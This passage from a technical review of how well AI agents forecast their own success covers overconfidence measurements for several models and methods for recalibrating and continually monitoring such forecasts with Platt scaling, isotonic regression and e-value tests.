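Task difficulty is a weaker explanation. SWE-Bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, so the same forecasts would exceed the success rate by more, but models can adjust their forecasts to difficulty. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested the same models on an easier and a harder set of tasks done by typing commands in a terminal. The success rate of Tmax-9B, a small model, fell from 55% to 32%, while its overconfidence rose only from 22 to 24 points. Difficulty also does little to explain why confidence would change direction within a run.

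The type of work may matter as well. In August 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues tested five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on web research and expert-level questions in *Last Step Matters*. The models were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The agents' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run, less than 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the end. Confidence rose 15 points from its average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was correct, and fell 6 points when it was wrong.

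They attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, which makes confidence in the abandoned line irrelevant. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. But steps after the last switch are nearer the end, when the agent has more evidence, so switching may account for only part of the rise. Some of the 0.85 may also come from recognising hard questions, as Hathidara's breakdown of pooled AUROC would suggest.

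None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A cleaner test would pause the same runs at the same steps and use the same wording to ask both the acting agent and a fresh reviewer for a forecast of success.

### Models tested in late 2026

Overconfidence also appears in tests published in October and November 2026. Suvarna and colleagues asked three models for their chance of success before each of 100 terminal tasks and averaged five answers. They estimated the true success rate from up to 32 attempts per task. Liu asked an agent for the probability that its own forecasting model would beat a benchmark over the next 360 months. For cases where the agent had concluded that its model would beat the benchmark, Liu compared this probability with what happened.

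| Model | Task | Average forecast | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | 80% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Predicting returns | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Predicting returns | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Predicting returns | 66% | 35% |

The gap of 18 points for Opus 5.5 is smaller than the 34 points for Opus 4.5 on finished patches, but this isn't evidence of progress because the tasks and prompts were different. The event predicted in Liu's test is also unusual, because a forecasting model that has found a real but weak signal can still do worse than the benchmark by bad luck, and runs that left no usable forecasting model counted as failures. A well-calibrated agent would have accounted for both risks in its predictions.

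In Suvarna and colleagues' results, large models look better calibrated than small ones partly because of a ceiling effect. GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time, so it could be at most 27 points overconfident on average. It was overconfident by 13 points, or 48% of that maximum, while Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 points, or 49% of its own maximum. Only Qwen3.5-9B, at 66% of its maximum, was clearly worse by this measure. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three, 0.21, but a constant forecast of its own success rate would have scored slightly better, at 0.20.

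Repeated attempts at the same task reveal forecasting errors that a single attempt could not. On a task about authenticating web connections, from a harder set of 89 tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its forecasts were lower for some hard tasks.

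The forecasts were also made from a prompt that contained the task but not the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate was 43% with one harness and 25% with another, so no single forecast could be right for both.

The one report of underconfidence is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which asked agents to estimate their own test scores after rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it estimated 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

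These results bear only indirectly on calibration, because a predicted score is not a probability of success. Opus 5's scores averaged about 97%, which left little room for its predictions to be too high. On the hardest program mentioned, a version of the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted around 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5% respectively. Opus 5 may tend to predict moderately high scores, which underestimate excellent work and overestimate bad work.

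The same agents' forecasts of completion time had a similar fault. Before starting, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs. This was close for Opus 4.8, which took 85 minutes on average, but far too long for GPT-5.5, which took 17.5. When one run took ten times as long as another, Opus 4.8's forecast for it was only about 1.7 times as long. The agents gave single numbers rather than distributions, so no one could check the forecasts' coverage or PIT values.

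Newer models still had trouble recognising wrong patches in November 2026. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), each model accepted or rejected about 1,090 patches. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong patches and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

These verdicts carry no probabilities, so they can't be tested for calibration, but they can be converted to an AUROC by treating "accept" as a high forecast and "reject" as a low one:

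AUROC = (1 + share of correct patches accepted − share of wrong patches accepted) / 2

This gives 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are within the range that Kaddour and colleagues found when older models judged finished patches, although the patches were different and a graded forecast can score higher than a simple verdict. With so many patches, the margin of error is about two points, so Opus 5.5's small advantage over chance is real. GPT-6 Astra's low acceptance of wrong patches came almost entirely from rejecting more patches overall.

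A stricter, one-sentence instruction had a similar effect in Liu's experiment. Agents were to claim success only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test that allowed for everything they had tried. GPT-6.1 Sol's false claims fell from 20% of the samples with no signal to none, but its correct claims also fell, from 59% to 6% of the samples with the strongest signal. A conventional statistical test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected about 25% of those signals. Opus 5.5 kept more of its ability to detect signals. Its false claims fell from 34% to 3%, and its correct claims fell from 74% to 45%.

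### Robot policies

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models assign a probability to each possible movement. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that these probabilities do not necessarily show how likely the robot is to complete its task, because the models learn to imitate demonstrated movements and never learn whether their own behaviour will succeed.

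It is also unclear how to combine the numbers. Suppose a robot gives each of 100 movements a probability of 95%. The average is 95% and the product is 0.6%, but neither is a forecast of whether the cup will end up on the shelf. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used the average and compared it with success in LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, with 500 trials for each group of tasks. It used simulation partly because collecting enough trials on real robots to measure the ECE would be too expensive.

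Other researchers get their forecasts from a separate world model, which generates a video of what the robot's movements would lead to. In *DreamTrue* (October 2026), people watched videos generated for 240 sequences of movements from four robot policies and judged whether each showed a success. Across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, the predicted success rates were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the baseline models. The baselines tended to show the robot completing the task after a grasp that had failed in reality, so their errors were largest where the true success rate was low.

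DreamTrue's overall bias was only 0.4 points, so its errors of 7 points were too low about as often as too high. Its fitted line, which predicts the forecast from the true success rate, is close to the diagonal. This doesn't establish calibration, which requires the reverse, that the true rate match the forecast among cases with the same forecast.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, also from October 2026, made a similar comparison with real robots. Its world model predicted the results of six policies in the same 90 sessions, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is strong evidence that the model can rank policies, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates match the real ones, because halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

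Both world models also received the movements the policy had chosen. A robot that reacts to what it sees chooses most of its movements during the task, so these results don't show how well the models would forecast a task before it starts.

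## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts and monitoring them in use

Nearly every language-model agent in the tests above overestimated its chances of success. A developer can often remove much of that error without changing the agent, by fitting a curve that converts each stated probability into a success rate estimated from past tasks. The curve doesn't help the agent distinguish tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail, and it can stop working when the agent or its tasks change.

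### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters, a and b. One common version uses the same line as Cox's calibration test:

ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

1. Set some tasks aside for fitting, and record their forecasts and outcomes.
2. Find the a and b that give the lowest average logarithmic score on those tasks.
3. Put every later forecast through the formula.

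For the 200-task agent, that test gave a = −0.69 and b = 0.70. The formula turns 90% into 70% and 60% into 40%. It also works for forecasts the agent hasn't yet made, turning 80% into 57%. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds and would stay at 100%, so the developer has to cap it first. Rossellini and colleagues describe a version that uses the stated probability instead of its log odds. That version turns 80% into 61% and 100% into 78%, so two tools that both offer "Platt scaling" can give different results.

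Isotonic regression assumes only that success rates don't fall as forecasts rise. The developer runs the pooling procedure from the isotonic reliability diagram and uses the resulting curve to correct later forecasts. In the six-task example, the curve was flat at 50% from 35% to 80%, so a new forecast of 70% becomes 50%. Six tasks are far too few for this, since the same curve turns 95% into 100% because of one success. Platt scaling is usually safer with small samples because it estimates only two numbers.

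Its weakness is that the true success rates may not follow its curve. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common forecasts in which Platt scaling leaves the forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Here is a version with invented success rates, using the stated probability in the formula:

| Stated forecast | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 5% | 70% | 60% |
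| After Platt scaling | 40% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| After isotonic regression | 32.5% | 32.5% | 65% | 65% |

After Platt scaling, tasks with a 45% forecast succeed 5% of the time. The scaling lowers the Cutoff Calibration Error (the largest total error over any range of forecasts) only from 0.15 to 0.10, and more data won't reduce it further. Isotonic regression brings the error to zero by giving some tasks with different forecasts the same one. Half of the tasks now get a forecast of 32.5%, and 32.5% of those succeed.

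For isotonic regression, Rossellini and colleagues prove that the Cutoff error on new tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the pattern of success rates. The proven limit is very loose, falling below 0.05 at 95% confidence only with about 500,000 tasks.

As a safeguard for Platt scaling, they also propose replacing the corrected forecasts with the base rate if the forecasts' measured Cutoff error exceeds a tolerance. They suggest a tolerance of about 22.4/√n, or 0.71 for 1,000 tasks, so the safeguard would almost never be triggered. A tolerance based on the error expected by chance, around 0.02 for 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, would be more useful.

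### What a correction can't add

When b is positive, Platt scaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties, but it uses no information about a task other than its forecast.

It helps to use other facts about the task, such as its type, when correcting forecasts. Suppose 200 tasks all have a corrected forecast of 70%, and 140 succeed. The tasks include 120 bug fixes, of which 96 succeed (80%), and 80 new features, of which 44 succeed (55%). Correcting the forecasts separately for each type lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.195 and lets the operator send the bug fixes to the agent first.

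### Why the final test needs different tasks

Isotonic regression always has an ECE of exactly zero on the tasks used to fit it, because each corrected forecast is the success rate of its group. It can also appear to improve discrimination on those tasks, as in the six-task example, where the AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.78 because pooling turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties. Neither result shows how well the corrected forecasts will perform on new tasks.

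A developer with plenty of data can fit the correction curve on one half and test it on the other. With little data, cross-validation is better because it uses every task for both fitting and testing. The developer divides the tasks into, say, five parts, corrects the forecasts in each part with a curve fitted to the other four, and scores all the corrected forecasts together. Repeated runs of one task must stay in the same part, or the curve will be tested on tasks whose outcomes were used to fit it.

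Kaddour and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.30 when they prompted GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, and 0.01 when they instead applied Platt scaling to its ordinary forecasts for finished patches. They don't say which tasks they used to fit the scaling curve, and the whole experiment had 100 tasks.

An ECE of 0.01 is better than a perfect forecaster would usually get. The patches succeeded 35% of the time. If every task had a true 35% chance of success, a forecaster who stated 35% each time would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks, from chance alone. Fitting the base rate on 50 tasks and testing it on the other 50 would give an average of about 0.08. We would therefore expect an ECE of 0.01 if the forecasts were fitted to the same tasks used to evaluate them, though luck could also produce it.

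Cross-validation could also produce an ECE this low, because the corrected forecasts were probably almost constant. The original forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, the corrected ones would typically lie within about seven percentage points of 35%. In the extreme case where every task has the same forecast, the base rates fitted in cross-validation average exactly 35%, and the ECE is close to zero if they all fall into one bin. The Brier score is a better guide. Always forecasting 35% gives a score of 0.23, and by the same rough calculation the corrected forecasts would score about 0.22.

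The comparison with the bug-finding prompt is also uneven, because Platt scaling was fitted to recorded outcomes and the prompt was not. A fairer test would apply Platt scaling to both sets of forecasts and score them on new tasks.

Whether developers can recalibrate also affects which raw forecast they should prefer. Kaddour and colleagues combined the forecasts made before a task with those made for the finished patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while taking the higher gave a worse ECE of 0.44 but a better AUROC of 0.68. Developers who can recalibrate should therefore prefer the higher forecast, if its advantage in AUROC holds up on more than 100 tasks, while those who can't would prefer the lower.

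### Forecasts from the whole run

Since recalibrating one number adds no discrimination, some researchers give the correction more to work with. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the probabilities a language model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. From a finished run, the software computes 48 features. They describe how those probabilities changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step, how the first and last steps looked, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then turns the features into a chance of success:

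ln(odds of success) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

The x's are the features, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted to runs with known outcomes. The "reduced" version sets many weights to zero to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues used cross-validation and compared the method with stated confidence and with token probabilities corrected by temperature scaling. In its usual form, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with its intercept, a, fixed at zero. The table gives the ECE, then the AUROC, for short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

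| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Last-step token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| Whole-run token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.077, 0.691 | 0.136, 0.643 | 0.433, 0.570 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduced | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

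The improvement in AUROC on the first two sets is the most valuable result, because no recalibration of a single forecast could have produced it. The large fall in ECE on HLE is less impressive than it looks. Temperature scaling fixes a at zero, so it can pull an overconfident forecast down towards 50% but never below it, which is little use when most runs fail. Ordinary Platt scaling would have been a stronger comparison. The new method's Brier score on HLE was 0.090, the same score a constant forecast of 10% would get if 10% of runs succeeded.

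Grading errors also make an ECE of 0.031 less certain. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. If it marked 5% of wrong answers as correct, the recorded success rate on a very hard set would be nearly five points too high, which is more than the reported ECE.

The method needs token probabilities, which some model providers don't offer. Its main results use complete runs, so they apply to deciding whether to accept finished work rather than whether to start it. Its simplicity helps when data are scarce. With 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, its errors were lower and less variable than those of neural networks that take the token probabilities directly as input. Zhang and colleagues report that a version trained on a mixture of data sets had the lowest ECE on GAIA, which was not in the mixture.

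### Training the agent to forecast

A developer can instead train the agent to state better probabilities using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Xuan and colleagues did this for tool-using agents in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026). According to Hathidara, their reward depended on whether the current answer was correct. Hathidara rewards confidence that matches the outcome of the whole attempt.

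In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters attempted each household task in ALFWorld six times and stated its confidence c at every step. With Y for the outcome of the attempt, each step earned

1 − (c − Y)²

which is one minus the Brier penalty. The training compared every attempt with the other attempts at the same task, and also rewarded success itself.

Hathidara tried four versions of this reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while a control that rewarded only the correct answer format stayed at 0.429. The agent's success rate hardly changed. Hathidara points out that much of the fall came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

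A constant forecast equal to that share would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, depending on the version. The trained agents' Brier scores fell in the same range, so the Brier score over all steps doesn't show that they beat a constant forecast. Over the first three steps, where long failures count for less, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with roughly 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast.

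Part of the remaining error probably comes from the reward. One version added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to keep confidence away from 0% and 100%. With that term, the scoring rule is no longer proper, because an agent that believes its chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2) / 1.4. If the true chance is 5.7%, the best forecast to state is 18%, and the agent trained with this term stated 16% on average.

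The combined reward also gives an agent less reason to succeed once it has stated a low chance of success. If success earns 1 and the Brier term has full weight, succeeding after a stated confidence of c earns 2c more than failing. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%. Hathidara's success rates show no clear harm from this, but a developer who trains for longer should watch for it.

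### What the trained agent learned

Confidence can be higher on successful attempts because the task is easy, because the attempt is at a stage that mostly successful attempts reach, or because the agent recognises that this attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these with four versions of the AUROC:

- **Pooled** compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one, so all three explanations can raise it.
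- **Between-task** gives every step its task's average confidence, which leaves only task difficulty.
- **Within-task** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes difficulty but not step number.
- **Depth-matched within-task** compares only the same step number of the same task, which leaves foresight about the attempt.

The table gives the results for the untrained agent and the range across the four trained versions. The first three measures cover the first three steps, and the last covers all steps.

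| AUROC | Untrained | Trained | Versions with a significant paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 4 of 4 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 | 1 of 4 |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 | None |
| Depth-matched within-task | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 | None |

After training, the agent recognised earlier and more accurately which tasks it would fail. In a check of 64 tasks with the randomness in its output switched off, the untrained agent gave a 50% chance of success at the first step of every task. After training, the pooled AUROC at that step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, but the within-task AUROC stayed at chance. An operator could use such forecasts to choose tasks, but there is no good evidence for using them to decide which of two attempts at the same task to stop.

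The within-task result is weak evidence that nothing changed, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the comparison with the format-only control couldn't establish that the confidence reward caused the rise.

In a separate experiment on recorded shopping tasks, six forms of the reward gave similar AUROCs, from 0.820 to 0.882. One of them was absolute error, which is improper and pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%. AUROC doesn't measure that fault, so these results don't justify using an improper rule.

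### Monitoring with a running bet

After a correction goes into use, the operator will want to check it continually, but repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. A test at the 5% level, applied at ten evenly spaced points in a growing record, has about a 19% chance of rejecting calibrated forecasts at least once.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values instead. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It works like the payout on a $1 bet against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds. The operator starts with $1 and stakes the whole balance on each task, so the balance is the product of the e-values so far. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the balance ever reaches K dollars is at most 1/K. With a threshold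 of $20, the operator can check the balance after every task, indefinitely, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

For a success forecast q, the monitor picks a rival probability r before the outcome is known. The payout is r/q after a success and (1 − r)/(1 − q) after a failure. Suppose the agent states 90% on every task and the monitor bets on 70%. A success multiplies the product by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and a failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the true rate is 90%, the average payout is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet has no advantage. Now suppose the agent succeeds only about 70% of the time:

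| Tasks so far | Successes | Failures | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 11 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 21.6 |

The twentieth task fails, which raises the product from 7.2 to 21.6 and triggers the alarm. With 18 successes and 2 failures, the product would have been about 0.1.

The guarantee holds for any r chosen in advance, but a poor choice makes the test weak. For example, betting on 70% would lose money if the agent were underconfident. The monitor can split its dollar between a bet that forecasts are too high and a bet that they are too low, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. It can also estimate r from earlier outcomes. It should never bet on 0% or 100%, because one contrary outcome would permanently reduce the product to zero.

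For completion times, Arnold and colleagues bet on the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the actual time. They fit a probability density curve to earlier PIT values, and the payout is the curve's height at the new value. The curve is U-shaped if earlier forecasts were too narrow. With one such curve, the payout is 1.87 for a PIT of 0.97 and 0.64 for a PIT of 0.50.

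After a long run of calibrated forecasts, a fixed bet is slow to detect a drop in the success rate. After 100 calibrated forecasts of 90%, the product from betting on 70% is typically around 0.00001. If the true rate then dropped to 70%, the alarm would take about 95 more tasks instead of 20. To limit this delay, the operator can start a new product each month. With 12 products a year, a threshold of 240 for each keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%.

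### Outcomes that arrive late

The running product assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. Suppose a robot states 90% for three trips on the same morning, and all three fail only when there is a storm, which happens one day in ten. Each forecast is calibrated, but on stormy days the three payouts of 3 multiply to 27, so the chance of a false alarm is 10% after one morning. Averaging the three payouts within each day and multiplying only across days solves this.

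For daily forecasts whose outcomes are known h days later, Arnold and colleagues split the record into h sequences. With a three-day delay, the first sequence holds days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second days 2, 5, 8, and the third days 3, 6, 9. The monitor multiplies the values within each sequence and averages the three products. If these are 45, 12 and 6, the average is 21.

That average is a valid e-value on a date fixed in advance, but raising the alarm the first time it reaches 20 can break the 5% guarantee. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) explain the corrected rule in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. The monitor averages the highest values each sequence has reached and divides by e × ln(h), where e is about 2.718 and h is the delay in days. For a three-day delay the divisor is 2.99, so the average of the highs must reach about 60 to raise the alarm.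 For a week's delay it must reach about 106.

Delay can also bias the record when failures and successes take different amounts of time to confirm. If a patch counts as a success after 30 days without being withdrawn, failures can be recorded from the first day but successes only on the thirtieth. The monitor should count each patch only after its 30 days have passed, even if it failed earlier, because otherwise the early record will consist entirely of failures.

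### What breaks a correction

A correction is fitted to one agent on one mix of tasks, so a new model version can make it useless. For example, a correction that lowers 90% forecasts to 70% will still do so if the new version's 90% forecasts are accurate. The relationship between a confidence signal and success can also reverse. On recorded TextWorld runs, Hathidara tested how well low entropy in the model's token probabilities (a sign of confidence in the wording) predicted success. The AUROC fell from 0.667 before confidence training to 0.399 after it. A correction fitted to that signal before training would have ranked the trained model's steps worse than chance.

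A change in the mix of tasks can make a correction inaccurate even if the agent stays the same. In the example with 120 bug fixes and 80 new features, a forecast of 70% is right on average. If new features grow from 40% to 60% of the tasks, the success rate falls to 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.55, or 65%. Separate corrections for the two kinds of task would still be accurate.

The operator could have seen this weakness before the mix changed. With a forecast of 70% on every task, the expected successes are 84 for the bug fixes and 56 for the new features. The actual numbers were 96 and 44, which are 2.4 and 2.9 standard deviations away. Both exceed 2.24, the limit for two tests at a joint 5% level. Useful ways to group tasks include type, length, customer and software version. The operator should choose the groups beforehand and can run a separate e-value product for each. With ten groups, a threshold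 of 200 for each product keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

Acting on forecasts can bias the data used for the next correction. Suppose an agent stops any run once its forecast falls below 30%, and the log records every stopped run as a failure. Of 100 runs stopped at a forecast of 25%, about 25 would have succeeded, but the log shows none. A new Platt curve fitted to this log would also lower forecasts slightly above 30%, so the agent would stop more runs and the next log would show even more failures. Human help on tasks with low forecasts causes the opposite error. In both cases, the operator should fit the correction only to runs chosen at random to continue without interference.

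### When to refit

Any change to the model, prompt, tools or time limit is a reason to retest the correction without waiting for an alarm. Until there are enough outcomes for that test, the operator can send more of the work to human reviewers.

If the cause of an alarm is unknown, operators need to find it before correcting the forecasts, because the fault may be temporary. Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that miscalibration came in episodes, such as during the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed these episodes, partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel over time. If a delivery robot's forecasts are miscalibrated during a week of storms, they might need a weather-based correction rather than a new calibration curve applied all year.

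Refitting on too few outcomes can make the forecasts less accurate. At a success rate of 70%, an estimate from 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If the forecasts have drifted by only three points, replacing them with the new estimate will usually increase the error. With 400 tasks the standard error is 2.3 points, and correcting a three-point drift makes sense. With few outcomes, the developer can keep the old slope b and re-estimate only a, which moves all the forecasts up or down together.

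The outcomes that set off the alarm tend to make the problem look worse than it is, because the alarm goes off after failures have piled up. The developer should include outcomes from after the alarm in the new fit, then restart the running product at 1 and update it using only forecasts made with the new correction.
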